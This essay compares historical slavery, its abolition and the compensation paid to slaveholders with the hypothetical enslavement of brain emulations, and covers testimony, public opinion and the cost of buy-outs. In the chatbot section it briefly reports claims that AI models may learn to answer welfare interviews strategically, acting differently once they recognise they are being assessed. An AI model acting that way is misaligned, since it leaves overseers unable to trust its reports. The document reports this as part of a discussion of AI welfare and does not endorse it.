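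Brown told 80,000 Hours that the end of slavery was "very unlikely" given the state of the world in the eighteenth century. Slavery was profitable and growing, and he knows of no slaveholding society that grew tired of it. People had talked about natural rights for centuries without applying them to slaves. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, and no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or force. He is more cautious there about the odds, saying only that today's consensus against slavery was not inevitable.

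The claim overstates Britain's influence. Pennsylvania and revolutionary France acted against slavery while Britain was still the leading slave trader. Kaufmann and Pape attribute France's second emancipation, in 1848, to revolution at home and not to British pressure. Brown himself thinks Massachusetts might have outlawed slavery without the American Revolution.

Figueroa and Fouka's results also suggest that British abolition depended less on luck than it might seem. Factories would have enriched the same sort of people even if the American colonies had stayed in the empire, and those people would sooner or later have wanted more say in Parliament. They might have chosen another cause, or taken up abolition thirty years later. But a powerful new class that disliked slavery and did not live off it made abolition more likely.

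### Who would campaign for emulations

British industry grew without needing slaves in the British West Indies. But an emulation industry's workers would be emulations, and it would probably be the fastest-growing business of its time. In Figueroa and Fouka's model, growth would then increase what the most powerful group earns from slavery. This would raise *y*, which keeps people from joining a campaign against slavery.

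Manchester gives some idea of how such an industry might behave. Its mills relied heavily on cotton grown by American slaves, and manufacturers could oppose slavery in Jamaica without losing any of that cotton. They were less united when the debate concerned their own supplies more directly. Four industrialists spoke on the slave trade in 1806–07, and only Sir Robert Peel defended it. He had made a fortune from spinning cotton and thought that his industry depended on the trade.

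Human workers who had lost their jobs to emulations would have their own quarrel with the owners, as Dissenters had with the bishops and the aristocracy, but they might not take the manufacturers' place in a campaign to free emulations. They might prefer a ban, since free emulations would compete for the same jobs. A ban could mean switching off the emulations already running. British working-class radicals complained that abolitionists cared more about distant slaves than about exploited workers at home, and people who had lost their jobs to emulations would have more reason to make that kind of complaint.

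Some businesses might help end the enslavement of emulations. A company that employed only free emulations would gain from a law against slavery if its rivals used slaves. Similarly, after 1833, West Indian planters who could no longer own slaves supported tougher action against the slave traders supplying Cuba and Brazil. Firms that sold electricity or computer chips would earn about the same whether the emulations using them were enslaved or free, so they would have little reason to defend slavery. But they would oppose any rule that reduced the number of emulations running.

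Voters who lived off emulated labour would also have to accept the cost of reform, which would depend on when it came. If early emulations produced a tenth of national income, each earning 1,000 and costing 100 to run, letting them keep the surplus would cost owners, and anyone who lived on the owners' dividends or taxes, 9 percent of national income. That is about five times what Britain gave up. If later emulations produced nine-tenths of national income but earned only 101 for every 100 they cost, the same reform would cost 0.9 percent, half of what Britain gave up. The British public paid higher sugar prices for about a decade, so the later reform might be affordable. Shorter hours or protection from deletion would cost more.

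Alternatively, a country with few emulations might free them first and then press others to follow. But if emulated labour were the main source of wealth and military power, that country would be too weak to press anyone. Hardly any slaves lived in Britain itself, which made it easier for British voters to condemn slavery. Yet Britain could press Brazil, and send warships to its harbours, because it had the world's strongest navy and one of the richest economies, and neither depended mainly on slaves.

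## The published accounts of people who had been enslaved

British abolitionists rarely asked slaves what they wanted, but a few former slaves told the public in books that campaigners sold, quoted and defended. Three of the best known are by Olaudah Equiano, Mary Prince and Frederick Douglass. All three were beyond their owners' reach before they published anything, and they still had to convince readers that their stories were true.

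### Three books and the attacks on them

Equiano bought his freedom in 1766 and then worked mainly as a sailor. His *Interesting Narrative* came out in London in the spring of 1789, a few weeks before William Wilberforce first asked the Commons to end the slave trade. Readers already knew something about slave ships from sailors and surgeons, but Equiano described the hold as a kidnapped child had seen it. He closed by appealing to self-interest, arguing that free Africans would buy British manufactured goods. To pay for the printing, he took advance orders from 311 people, including the Prince of Wales. He kept the copyright and spent years touring Britain and Ireland to sell the book, which reached its ninth edition in 1794.

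In April 1792, while Parliament was debating the slave trade, two London newspapers reported that Equiano came from a Danish island in the Caribbean and had never seen Africa. He answered by naming people who had met him when he first reached England, before he spoke English. In 1999, the literary scholar Vincent Carretta drew attention to a 1759 baptism record and a 1773 ship's muster roll that give Equiano's birthplace as Carolina. Historians still disagree about where he was born. If the records are right, he must have learned about the crossing from people who had made it, so his account would be second-hand but not necessarily false.

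Prince came to London from Antigua in 1828 with her owners, the Wood family, and then left them. English law let her leave, but she would have become a slave again if she had gone home to her husband in Antigua. She found work with Thomas Pringle, the secretary of the Anti-Slavery Society, and dictated her story to a guest in his house, Susanna Strickland. Pringle edited it and published it in 1831, when the campaign for emancipation was at its height, and it went through three editions that year. Prince, who had worked in salt ponds until her legs were covered in sores, said that "all slaves want to be free," contradicting the planters, who often claimed that their slaves were content.

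When a women's antislavery society in Birmingham asked for proof, Pringle's wife and three other women examined Prince's back and described the scars. James MacQueen, a writer for the planters' side, attacked Prince's morals in *Blackwood's Magazine* and portrayed her as Pringle's tool. Pringle sued the magazine's London publisher and won £5. Prince's former owner then sued Pringle over the book and won £25, because Pringle could not bring witnesses from the Caribbean. In court, Prince said she had told Strickland about her relationship with a white ship's captain. The book left this out, although Pringle had assured readers that it omitted nothing important. He probably wanted to protect her reputation, but the omission gave her enemies a real example of tampering.

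Frederick Douglass escaped from Maryland in 1838 and became a lecturer for the Massachusetts Anti-Slavery Society. He spoke so well that audiences began to doubt he had ever been a slave, and a colleague advised him to keep "a little of the plantation manner of speech." He wrote his *Narrative* in 1845 partly to dispel these doubts, and named owners, overseers and places that anybody could check. The abolitionists William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips vouched for him in the opening pages. The book sold about 5,000 copies in four months and about 30,000 in five years.

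A white man named A. C. C. Thompson, who had known Douglass in Maryland, wrote in a letter to a newspaper that the slave he remembered was uneducated and could not have written such a book. Douglass thanked Thompson for confirming that he had been a slave there, and printed the letter in an edition he sold in Ireland. But his owner could also learn from the book where to find him. Douglass spent nearly two years in Britain and Ireland, and supporters there bought his freedom before he went home.

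### Courts, schools and Congress

While Douglass was a slave, white carpenters beat him badly in a Baltimore shipyard. His owner's brother took him to a magistrate, who would do nothing without a white witness. Douglass wrote that if the men had killed him in front of a thousand black people, their combined testimony would not have been enough. Most slave states had the same rule, as did most British colonies in the Caribbean into the 1820s. An owner or overseer who made sure only slaves were watching could commit almost any crime against them. Britain had no such rule, but the official inquiry into the slave trade in 1788 did not call Equiano as a witness, although he had offered evidence.

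Several southern states also made it a crime to teach slaves to read or write. North Carolina's legislators said in 1830 that literacy caused discontent and rebellion. Maryland had no such law, but when Douglass's mistress in Baltimore began teaching him the alphabet, her husband made her stop. Douglass learned the rest from white boys in the street, sometimes giving them bread in return.

*The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics* (Jenkins and Stewart, 2003) describes how slaveholders in Congress tried to keep the subject of slavery out of the House of Representatives. In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society posted pamphlets to white southerners, and southern postmasters confiscated and destroyed them. The society then organised petitions to Congress, mostly for an end to slavery in the District of Columbia, where the Constitution plainly gave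 Congress the power to act. The House usually sent awkward petitions to a committee and ignored them. In May 1836 it voted by 117 to 68 to set aside every paper about slavery without sending it to a committee. Members renewed the ban three times, and in January 1840 they made it a standing rule and stopped receiving such petitions at all.

John Quincy Adams, a former president who led the fight against the ban, asked in February 1837 whether it covered a petition that appeared to come from slaves. Southern members tried to censure him. Their motion failed, but the House voted that slaves had no right to petition it. The petition turned out to be a request that Congress leave slavery alone, and Adams suspected that a master had talked his slaves into signing it.

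The ban seems to have helped the abolitionists. The society had about 400 local chapters in 1835 and more than 2,000 by 1840, though it was growing quickly before the ban began. Jenkins and Stewart explain that most white northerners cared little about the liberties of black people but a good deal about their own freedom to speak and assemble. The majority for the ban fell from 49 votes in 1836 to six in 1840, and the House dropped it in December 1844. A law that stopped only emulations from petitioning would not restrict human voters, so it probably would not provoke them in the same way. Owners would risk more of a backlash if they tried to silence humans who spoke up for emulations.

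### Whether the books changed anything

Nobody appears to have measured how any of the three books affected votes, petitions or opinion. Sales figures show that people bought them, but many buyers were probably abolitionists already.

The dates rule out some of the larger claims about these books' influence. The first mass petitions against the slave trade reached Parliament in 1788, the year before Equiano published. The much bigger wave of 1791–92 came while he was on tour, and a historian could compare his route with the places that Figueroa and Fouka have matched to petitions. But Equiano went where he had friends to put him up and sell the book, and those towns might have petitioned anyway. Prince's book came out when the campaign already had branches across the country, and Douglass's came out five months after the House dropped the petition ban.

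The best-selling antislavery book was *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852), a novel by Harriet Beecher Stowe, a white woman. It sold about 300,000 copies in the United States in its first year, ten times as many as Douglass's *Narrative* had sold in five years. Stowe drew on accounts by former slaves, so their testimony also reached people who never read those accounts.

The books clearly gave campaigners specific details. After 1845, a defender of slavery in Maryland had to answer accounts of named people on named farms, and Thompson's attempt to do so hurt his own side.

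### Testimony that an owner can edit

An emulation would have some advantages over formerly enslaved writers. It could already read and would speak as well as its original had. Relatives could ask it about a childhood holiday or a family quarrel, and the right answers would be better evidence of its identity than anything Equiano's friends could offer, because they would show that the copying had preserved the original's memories. But they would not show how the owner treated the emulation, and people who thought it felt nothing would say that any good copy would know such things.

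The larger problem is that an emulation would usually have to tell its story while running on its owner's computer. Prince told hers in Pringle's house, where the Woods could not punish her or change what she remembered. An owner who wanted a contented witness could restore a copy saved before any mistreatment began. That copy could honestly say that nobody had ever hurt it, and it would have no scars to examine.

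The owner could also repeat the interview. Suppose an emulation says it is happy with its work only one time in twenty, depending on its mood and how the interviewer phrases the question. If the owner runs 100 interviews, each starting from the same saved copy, the chance of at least one happy answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. At Hanson's typical speed, 100 one-hour interviews would take six minutes in total. The owner could then publish one unedited recording and delete the other 99 copies.

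Campaigners who got hold of a copy could do the same thing until it said something heartbreaking. Most presumably wouldn't, but the owner would accuse them of it, much as MacQueen accused Pringle. A single recording would therefore prove very little for either side. Better evidence would require an outside examiner to pick a copy at random from those at work, ask it unannounced questions, and see a complete log of every interview and every change to the file. An owner who ran the copies on private compute could refuse all of this.

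If Caplan is right that owners would select docile minds, many emulations might sincerely say that they did not want to be free, and their owners might not need to tamper with their answers. An examiner could confirm that nobody had tampered with an answer and still not know whether the emulation's original would have said the same.

The courts could also bring back something like the old rule on testimony. American federal courts take evidence from any "person" who is competent to give it, and a judge might not regard an emulation as a person. Its statements might still be admissible as computer output, but somebody would have to vouch for the computer, normally its owner. The testimony of a million copies with the same complaint would then count for no more than that of Douglass's thousand witnesses.

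### What chatbots have done to such claims

People now often hear software talk about its feelings, and they have good reasons to distrust it. Comșa (2026) points out in *AI and Consciousness* that developers train chatbots to imitate human writing, including what people write about their inner lives. Some chatbots have claimed to read a passage aloud to check how it flows. Developers then train them further in how to talk about consciousness. When Comșa asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026 whether it was conscious, it answered no. Comșa attributes that answer to training too, so a denial is about as uninformative as a claim to be conscious.

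Companies that interview their own models already face the same suspicion. Anthropic publishes assessments of its models' welfare, but the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the models are learning how to answer the interviewers, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter of June 2026. He cites measurements of one model's internal activity that look markedly happier once it has recognised a welfare interview. The models advised against taking their answers at face value and asked for checks against their internal states. An emulation could sensibly ask for the same checks, but its owner would hold the data needed to make them.

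Some people are very willing to believe that an AI is conscious. After three days of conversation with Anthropic's Claude, the biologist Richard Dawkins announced that it was, and several researchers replied that he had mistaken fluent language for experience. They had good grounds for saying so about a chatbot, but many people would probably make the same objection to an emulation, even though its fluency would come from a copied brain.

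Emulations' claims to have feelings might also be hard to pick out from those of chatbots. Suppose that one talking program in a hundred is an emulation that truthfully says it has feelings, and that the other 99 are chatbots that have none. If 14 percent of the chatbots say the same thing, only about 7 percent of the claims come from emulations. The 14 percent is the median guess for sociable AI systems without experiences in a survey of 67 researchers and forecasters, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025). Listeners could judge the claims better if they had proof of which programs came from a scan, but they would have to get that proof from the company that did the scanning.

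### Whether people would believe an emulation

The most direct evidence comes from *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, by Ali Ladak and Lucius Caviola, which reports five experiments with 3,455 participants. Caviola described the main one in *A Future with Digital Minds?*, a PRISM podcast interview. More than 1,000 American adults imagined living in 2100 and meeting a warm, slightly shy colleague called Emma on a video call, then learning that she was an AI. They rated from 0 to 100 how far she had real feelings. For comparison, they rated a human close to 100, a chimpanzee a little lower, an ant at about 45 and ChatGPT at about 10.

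Ladak and Caviola assigned people at random to one of six versions of the story. The first five build on each other, while the last gives Emma a different history.

| What participants learned about Emma | Average rating of her feelings |
|---|---|
| She looks and behaves like a human | Just above ChatGPT |
| Experts also agree that she is conscious | Between ChatGPT and the ant |
| The participant has also grown close to her over a year | Still below the ant |
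| She is also an exact digital copy of a human brain | Very slightly below the ant |
| She also has a lifelike robot body | Level with the ant |
| She was a human friend from childhood, and surgeons gradually replaced her neurons with chips | Above the ant, but closer to it than to the chimpanzee |

The fourth version describes an emulation, and it did no better than an insect even though every expert supported it. The last version did best, but in it Emma kept her human body and never stopped living. An emulation made from a dead person's brain would have the person's memories, but not the human body or the uninterrupted life. It might help if relatives confirmed that they recognised her, but none of the versions included this.

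People disagreed about the more advanced Emmas more than the averages suggest. Many gave them very low ratings and many others gave very high ones. This matters politically because a committed minority did most of the campaigning for abolition in Britain. Caviola also warns that people are bad at predicting how they will feel about a technology they have never encountered.

The sample may have been too sceptical as well. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, list this research among studies that recruit through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. They asked 1,510 Prolific users and 1,099 adults from a more representative panel the same questions. The Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI and rated how much mind it has about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale. A correction of that size might place the emulated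 Emma above the ant but still far below the chimpanzee.

People are much more generous toward AIs when a question assumes that the AIs are sentient, or able to feel. In 2021, the Sentience Institute asked 1,232 American adults about sentient AIs. About 75 percent agreed that sentient AIs deserved respect, and 48 percent that they belonged in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests society should consider. In the institute's 2023 survey, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI and that one in five thought some AI was already sentient. Owners of emulations would therefore have a strong incentive to keep the argument focused on whether emulations feel anything.

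Pauketat and colleagues published the latest results, from late 2024, in February 2026. In the representative panel, 17 percent believed that sentient AI existed, 45 percent did not and 38 percent were unsure. Two-thirds supported a ban on developing sentient AI, which could become support for banning emulations instead of freeing them. No 2026 survey appears to have included questions about emulations.

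In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked their experts to imagine the world ten years after the creation of the first digital mind, meaning a computer system with subjective experience. About 50 of them answered each question about public opinion. Their median forecasts were that 60 percent of citizens would believe digital minds existed, 50 percent would support basic protection from harm, and 30 percent would support civil rights such as self-ownership. Only one expert in ten expected a majority to support civil rights. The experts may overrate the issue, since many of them work on it. Caviola and Saad also told them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system and not an emulation. The experts considered brain simulations more likely to be capable of experience in principle, but the public might not share that view.

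The experts gave an 88 percent chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would persistently claim to have good or bad experiences, and a 70 percent chance that as many would demand civil rights. But they also expected about one digital mind in nine to consistently and falsely deny its experiences, and some pointed out that companies have good reasons to train such claims away. Slaveholders could stop enslaved people from learning to write, but they could not train them to stop wanting freedom.

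People may treat an emulation better than their beliefs about it would suggest. Caviola told PRISM about an experiment in which Americans talked to a version of ChatGPT that claimed to suffer, and could then press a button to hurt it for an extra five cents. Most rated its capacity to suffer at or near zero, and the conversation raised their ratings only slightly, but on average they pressed the button in fewer than half of the three rounds. Several explained that they didn't want to be the kind of person who would do it. Caplan had expected people to behave worse than their survey answers would suggest. In this experiment they behaved better, though refusing cost them only five cents a round.

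## Britain's payment to slaveholders in 1833

In 1831 Mary Prince told British readers how her owners had treated her. Two years later Parliament voted to pay slaveholders £20 million for the loss of enslaved people like her, and to pay those people nothing. The sum was about 5 percent of a year's GDP, according to Marginal Revolution, and 40 percent of the government's annual spending, according to Dawn.

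### Setting and dividing the £20 million

The government first offered the planters a loan of £15 million. Slaveholders had seats in both Houses of Parliament, and within weeks the loan had become a gift of £20 million. The historian Catherine Hall told The Voice that ministers needed the slaveholders' consent, and that people already expected the state to pay for private property it took. *When Cape Slavery Ended* (Ekama, Fourie and colleagues, 2020) explains that the planters' side won by treating slaves and land as the same kind of property. Parliament was full of landowners, and on this reasoning their land would not be safe if Parliament could take slaves without paying.

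Slaveholders got less than half the market price of their slaves. The *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833* (Irish Statute Book) required commissioners to multiply the number of registered slaves in each of 19 colonies by their average sale price there over the eight years to 1830, and to divide the £20 million fund among the colonies in proportion to the results. According to Anson and Bennett (2022), *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*, the commissioners valued the 68,613 slaves in Mauritius at £69 14s 3d each, or £4.78 million in all, and allotted their owners £2.11 million, which is 44 percent. The figures for the Cape Colony give the same percentage. If £20 million was 44 percent of the total, the slaves in all 19 colonies were worth about £45 million. The owners also got unpaid work from the former slaves during the apprenticeship.

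Within each colony, the commissioners sorted slaves into classes and paid owners the class average for each person. A Cape farmer named van Blerk received £178 for seven people whom appraisers had valued at £569. Some owners of sick or unskilled people received more than the appraised value. In the Cape district of George, the appraisers were local slaveholders who inflated the values to help their neighbours. An appraiser from another district reported them, and outsiders had to value everyone again.

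A group of financiers led by Nathan Rothschild and Moses Montefiore lent the government £15 million, and the government issued the other £5 million as stock. Payments began in August 1835. Slaveholders received nothing until their colony had passed its own law to carry out the act, so those in Barbados and the Virgin Islands, where the assemblies were slow, had to wait. The Treasury did not finish repaying the debt until 2015, so British taxpayers descended from the slaves helped to pay for it.

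McClelland (2020), in *Legacies of British Slave-ownership, 1760-1880*, counts about 47,000 people who claimed a share of the payment. He belongs to a team at University College London that has built a public database from the claims. About 3,000 of the owners who received money lived in Britain. According to The Independent, the largest sum, £106,769, went to John Gladstone, the father of a future prime minister. But many claimants were much less wealthy. Draper, in *The Price of Emancipation*, shows that slave property had spread through British families as legacies, annuities and marriage settlements, and describes a "feeding frenzy" once the government put a price on it. Ownership of emulations might spread in a similar way if pension funds held shares in the companies that ran them. Many voters who had never met an emulation would then have a claim to compensation.

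Claimants or their agents had to collect the money in London. Anson and Bennett traced 219 awards for the Virgin Islands, and owners collected only ten of them in person. One London firm reportedly earned £25,000 in commission from 1,302 awards to planters in Mauritius. Many small owners at the Cape sold their claims at a discount.

### Making the enslaved pay in the northern United States

About thirty emancipations freed more than 7.5 million people in the Americas between 1777 and 1888. Beauvois, in *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition*, shows that governments compensated owners with money, land or the labour of the people they were freeing. The northern United States used labour as compensation. Most of its laws freed nobody immediately. Children born to slave mothers after a certain date became free only after working for the mother's owner until an age between 18 and 28, depending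 on the state and often on the child's sex.

The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman called gradual emancipation "philanthropy at bargain prices" in the title of a 1974 article. They argued that the laws put most of the cost on the enslaved. Taxpayers paid almost nothing. In Pennsylvania, where the age of freedom was 28, an owner fed a child for some years and then had well over a decade of work from the teenager and young adult. The owner lost only what the person would have earned after 28. At 6 percent interest, a dollar that arrives in 28 years is worth about 20 cents today, so the owner of a newborn gave up little.

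Owners could avoid even this loss by selling people to states where slavery would continue. Laws against such sales did not stop them entirely, because a New Yorker could make a profit of about £40 by smuggling an able-bodied slave south. An owner of emulations could send them abroad as files in seconds.

### Delaware, Washington and the price of the South

In November 1861, seven months into the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln drafted a plan for Delaware, a slave state that had stayed in the Union and had only 1,798 slaves. According to Civil War Notebook (2011), Congress would have provided $900,000 in ten yearly instalments, or about $500 for each slave, and an assessor in each county would have set the individual prices. Slavery would not have ended completely until 1893. Lincoln's allies never introduced the bill, as Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Compensated Emancipation* recounts. A history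 of Lincoln's views on race, quoted by Delaware Liberal (2008), attributes the plan's failure to fear that freed black people would claim equal rights.

Lincoln then argued that buying the slaves' freedom would cost less than continuing the war. The war was costing $2 million a day, so at $400 each, Delaware's slaves would cost less than half a day of fighting. Lincoln Studies (2008) reports that he priced the slaves of Maryland, Kentucky, Missouri and the District of Columbia at a little over $173 million, or 87 days of fighting. Most of the congressmen from the border states rejected the proposal. By the end of 1865 slavery was over in all of these states, and slaveholders there could no longer sell under Lincoln's plan.

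Owners in Washington, D.C., could not refuse, because Congress governed the city directly. In April 1862 Congress freed the slaves there and offered loyal owners an average of up to $300 a person. According to the U.S. Senate, commissioners approved more than 930 petitions covering 2,989 people. The law, reproduced in Teaching American History's *District of Columbia Emancipation Act*, rejected claims for anyone whom an owner brought into the city after it passed, and did not accept an owner's oath as evidence of a claim.

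In 1973 the economist Claudia Goldin estimated that the market value of all American slaves in 1860 was $2.7 billion. According to Creative Loafing, she started from New Orleans auction prices, adjusted them for age, and conceded that a workable scheme to buy the slaves' freedom might have cost more. At Lincoln's figure of $2 million a day, $2.7 billion would have paid for 1,350 days of the war, which lasted about 1,460. The Union therefore spent roughly as much money on the war as the slaves' estimated market value, and more than 600,000 soldiers also died.

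But nobody in 1860 knew what the war would cost, and $2.7 billion was a huge sum for the country to raise. Research by Hornbeck and Logan, described by Chicago Booth, implies a GDP of about $4 billion, so the slaves were worth two-thirds of a year's output. Britain's slaves, at £45 million, were worth about 11 percent of its GDP. Hornbeck and Logan also estimate that an owner gained about $60 a year from a slave, while slavery cost that slave at least $100. Freedom was therefore worth more to the slaves than slavery was to their owners. But the slaves had no money to buy it with, and northern taxpayers would have paid mostly for other people's benefit.

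Britain's buy-out worked because the rest of the economy was much richer than the slaveholders, and because the colonies already kept registers of slaves. The planters also had good reason to settle. After the revolt in Jamaica and the reform of Parliament, they could expect to lose their slaves fairly soon, and 44 percent of the slaves' value was better than nothing. A buy-out failed in Delaware in 1861, even though the slaves there were cheap and easy to count, because their owners still thought they could keep them.

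### What it would cost to buy out the owners of emulations

An owner who cares only about money will sell a copy for the value of its future surplus. If the copy yields a surplus *s* every year forever and the interest rate is *r*, that value is *s*/*r*. At 5 percent interest, a surplus of 1 a year is worth 20, because 20 in the bank would earn 1 a year.

Interest rates might be far higher in an emulation economy. Hanson expects such an economy to double every month or so, and nobody would lend at 5 percent a year if they could double their money in a month by investing it elsewhere. Doubling every month corresponds to a continuous interest rate of 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3 a year, so the same surplus is worth only 0.12. The table also shows the price of an early emulation, when each one earned 1,000 and cost 100 to run.

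| Interest rate | Price of a copy with a surplus of 1 | Price of a copy with a surplus of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent a year | 20 | 18,000 |
| Matches an economy that doubles every year | 1.44 | 1,298 |
| Matches an economy that doubles every month | 0.12 | 108 |

If early emulations produced a tenth of national income while interest rates were still 5 percent, buying all of them would cost 1.8 years of national income, far more relative to income than Goldin's figure for the South. If later emulations produced nine-tenths of national income, and interest rates matched an economy that doubled every month, buying them would cost about 0.1 percent of national income. A government that waited could pay much more easily, but millions of emulations might live and die as slaves in the meantime.

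Someone would have to pay the owners, even if the price were low. The freed emulations could not easily do so, because the interest on a price of 0.12 would be 1 a year, which is their whole surplus. They would hand over as much as they had under slavery, unless freedom made them work better. A tax on computers would take the money from much the same companies that received it, so the owners as a group would gain nothing. Britain avoided this problem because most of its taxpayers owned no slaves. A buy-out of emulations would need a large source of income outside the industry, which is more likely to exist early on, when the price is highest.

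Gradual emancipation on the northern model would be even worse for emulations than it was for children in Pennsylvania. With interest rates this high, half of a copy's value to its owner comes from the next month of work, and nearly all of it from the next year. Owners might therefore willingly agree to free every emulation after a year. But at 1,000 times human speed, a year would feel like a thousand years, far longer than Hanson expects an emulation to stay competitive. Even a one-month term would mean about 83 subjective years of service.

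### Copies made for the count

An owner of emulations who heard that compensation was coming could produce a million copies within a week. At £20 a copy, an owner with 1,000 copies could make 999,000 more and claim £20 million instead of £20,000. Slaveholders could not have increased their claims this way, because they could not produce new adult field hands that quickly.

A fixed fund like Britain's would protect taxpayers from owners who make copies to collect more compensation, but it wouldn't protect other owners. Suppose two companies have a million copies each and would split the fund equally. If one triples its copies, it gets three-quarters of the money, so the other has to make more copies too. This would create millions of extra people who weren't needed for work. Their owners might delete them as soon as the money arrived. Otherwise, they would be legally free but have no one to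 pay for their electricity.

The commissioners could refuse to pay for copies that were only in storage. Running an emulation costs 100 a year, or 0.27 a day, so at a price of 0.12, owners could run an idle copy for about ten and a half hours before the cost exceeded the payment. At a price of 20, they could run it for 73 days. Owners could also run the extra copies at a thousandth of normal speed, for roughly a thousandth of the cost.

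If the government paid for registered machines, owners would get no extra money for making copies. It would work out how many emulations each computer could run at a standard speed and pay for that capacity, whether the computer held one fast emulation or a million slow ones. Owners could still buy more computers before the count, but chip factories take months to expand, and manufacturers keep records of what they have sold. The government could also pay only for machines delivered before it announced the plan, a stricter version of Washington's rule against paying for slaves brought in late. Owners who ran emulations on private computers would have a reason to declare their machines.

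This method would overpay some owners, as the class averages did at the Cape. A company whose computers had mostly run chatbots would claim that they had run emulations, and inspectors would need old activity logs to disprove it. Worse, an owner could take the money, free every running emulation, and keep their files. Britain did not face this problem, because planters could not copy the people they freed. The government could hold back part of the payment until inspectors had searched for hidden files, though at these interest rates owners would insist on interest for any delay. Britain paid interest on its £20 million from August 1834.

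### Whether owners should be paid

Many abolitionists hated the idea of compensation. They had argued for decades that nobody could own a human being, and paying slaveholders seemed to concede that somebody could. IBW21's *British Treasury's tweet shows slavery still misunderstood* describes how they agonised over it. William Wilberforce, on his deathbed, still thanked God that England was "willing to give twenty millions sterling for the abolition of slavery." Marginal Revolution defends the payment as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery, but grants that ideally the money would have gone to the slaves.

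Econlib's *Slavery, Compensation, and the Limits of Economics* points out that slavery ended without bloodshed in the British colonies and in Washington, where governments paid slaveholders. This is weak evidence that payment prevents wars, because the slaveholders who cooperated in return for payment were in no position to fight. In Britain's American colonies, slaves made up about four-fifths of the population, and the planters relied on British forces for protection. Washington's slaveholders lived in the Union's capital, surrounded by its army. Southern slaveholders could and did fight, and few of them wanted to sell.

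There is still a strong case for paying to end slavery peacefully. Without the £20 million, the planters' friends in Parliament might have delayed the act for years, keeping 800,000 people enslaved. For them, an early end to slavery was probably worth a payment to people who did not deserve it. Owners of emulations might have more leverage than the planters did, because they could threaten to delete the emulations or to shut down the banks and power stations that relied on them. A government might reasonably decide to pay.

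But expecting such a payment would encourage people to create more slaves. An investor who knows that the government will buy out owners at 44 percent of the market price risks less money. A legislature could reduce this danger by announcing, before anybody builds an emulation, that it will never pay for one. This would not deprive anybody of property, because nobody would own an emulation yet. The promise would be hard to keep once the industry had become as influential as the planters were in 1833.

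Whatever the owners received, freed emulations would also need money, because they would have to pay for the computers that keep them conscious. Freed slaves in the Caribbean started with nothing, but they had no such expense. If the government gave an emulation the same 0.12 that it gave the owner, the money would keep the emulation running for ten and a half hours. At 1,000 times human speed, that would feel like more than a year, which might be long enough to find a job if the owners of the computers were hiring.

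## Slaveholding legislatures and the defence of slavery in the American South

Parliament could buy out the slaveholders partly because most of its members owned no slaves, whereas in the American South slaveholders wrote the laws. In January 1832, Virginia's legislature held the fullest debate on ending slavery that took place in any southern legislature. Five months earlier, Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher, had led a revolt in the state that killed about 55 white people.

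### Virginia's vote in 1832

Thomas Jefferson Randolph, a slaveholder and grandson of the former president, proposed that children born to enslaved mothers from 4 July 1840 should become the property of the state, girls at 18 and boys at 21. The state would then hire them out until they had earned enough to pay for their passage out of the country. Nobody would have left slavery under this plan before 1858, and an owner could have avoided it by selling the children out of state before they reached those ages.

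A committee of the House of Delegates, the lower house, reported that it was "inexpedient, for the present" to pass any law for abolition. William Preston, a delegate from the western mountains, moved an amendment declaring such laws expedient. Nat Turner Project's *General Assembly Vote, January 25, 1832* reproduces the roll calls. An opponent first tried to postpone the question indefinitely and lost by 71 votes to 60. Preston's amendment then lost by 73 to 58. All 60 delegates who had voted to postpone voted against it, as did 13 who had voted against postponing. If eight delegates had changed sides, the House would have declared in favour of abolition, though it would still have had to agree on a plan.

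The vote split the state at the Blue Ridge Mountains. Delegates from the west supported Preston 49 to 6, and those from the east opposed him 67 to 9. Slaves made up about half of the population in the east but only about one person in seven in the west. The east had about 54 percent of white Virginians but 58 percent of the seats. Dividing the seats by white population would have given the west five or six more, narrowing the result but not reversing it.

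Some slaveholders were open to ending slavery. Randolph voted for Preston's amendment, and the governor, John Floyd, had raised the possibility of making Virginia a free state. *More than 1,800 congressmen once enslaved Black people* (Weil, Blanco and Dominguez, 2022) reports, from the 1810 census, that Floyd had enslaved four people. The 58 delegates who voted for the amendment argued that slavery kept the state poor and endangered white families. The slaves were not their main concern, and most of them wanted black people to leave Virginia once freed. The House eventually resolved to wait for public opinion to develop, and the legislature banned black people from preaching.

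### Whether slaveholders have to be outnumbered

Weil and colleagues make a similar comparison for the United States Senate's April 1864 vote on the Thirteenth Amendment, to abolish slavery. Of the nine senators who had ever owned slaves, three voted yes, compared with 35 of the other 40. Both of Delaware's senators, who still owned slaves in 1860, voted no. The nine mostly represented border states where many voters also opposed the amendment, so one cannot tell from the count whether a senator was following his own interest or his state's.

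The amendment needed two-thirds of the votes cast in the Senate and passed 38 to 6. If the eleven states that had left the Union had kept their 22 senators, and all of them had voted no, it would have received only 58 percent of the votes and failed.

Votes like these suggest that a society abolishes slavery only when slaveholders are a minority of the people who decide, and much of the record fits this. In 1833, slave owners in Parliament were less likely than other members to vote with the anti-slavery side, but they were too few to win. In the last Congress before the Civil War, nearly 100 Democrats were slaveholders, compared with one member of the Republican Party, which went on to abolish slavery.

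In most of the apparent exceptions, somebody other than the owners decided. The tsar freed Russia's serfs in 1861 over the objections of many nobles, who had no vote on it. Maryland had sent mostly slaveholders to Congress, but it abolished slavery in 1864 by a majority of 375 votes in a referendum. Most of its voters owned no slaves, and the state had barred Confederate sympathisers from voting. About half of the Quakers around Philadelphia owned slaves in 1688, but the historian Jean Soderlund found that slaveholders had become a small minority among the leaders of the yearly meeting by the time it acted against slavery. Brazil is the hardest case to explain this way, because landowners dominated the parliament that ended slavery there in 1888, though by then slaves were already leaving the plantations in large numbers.

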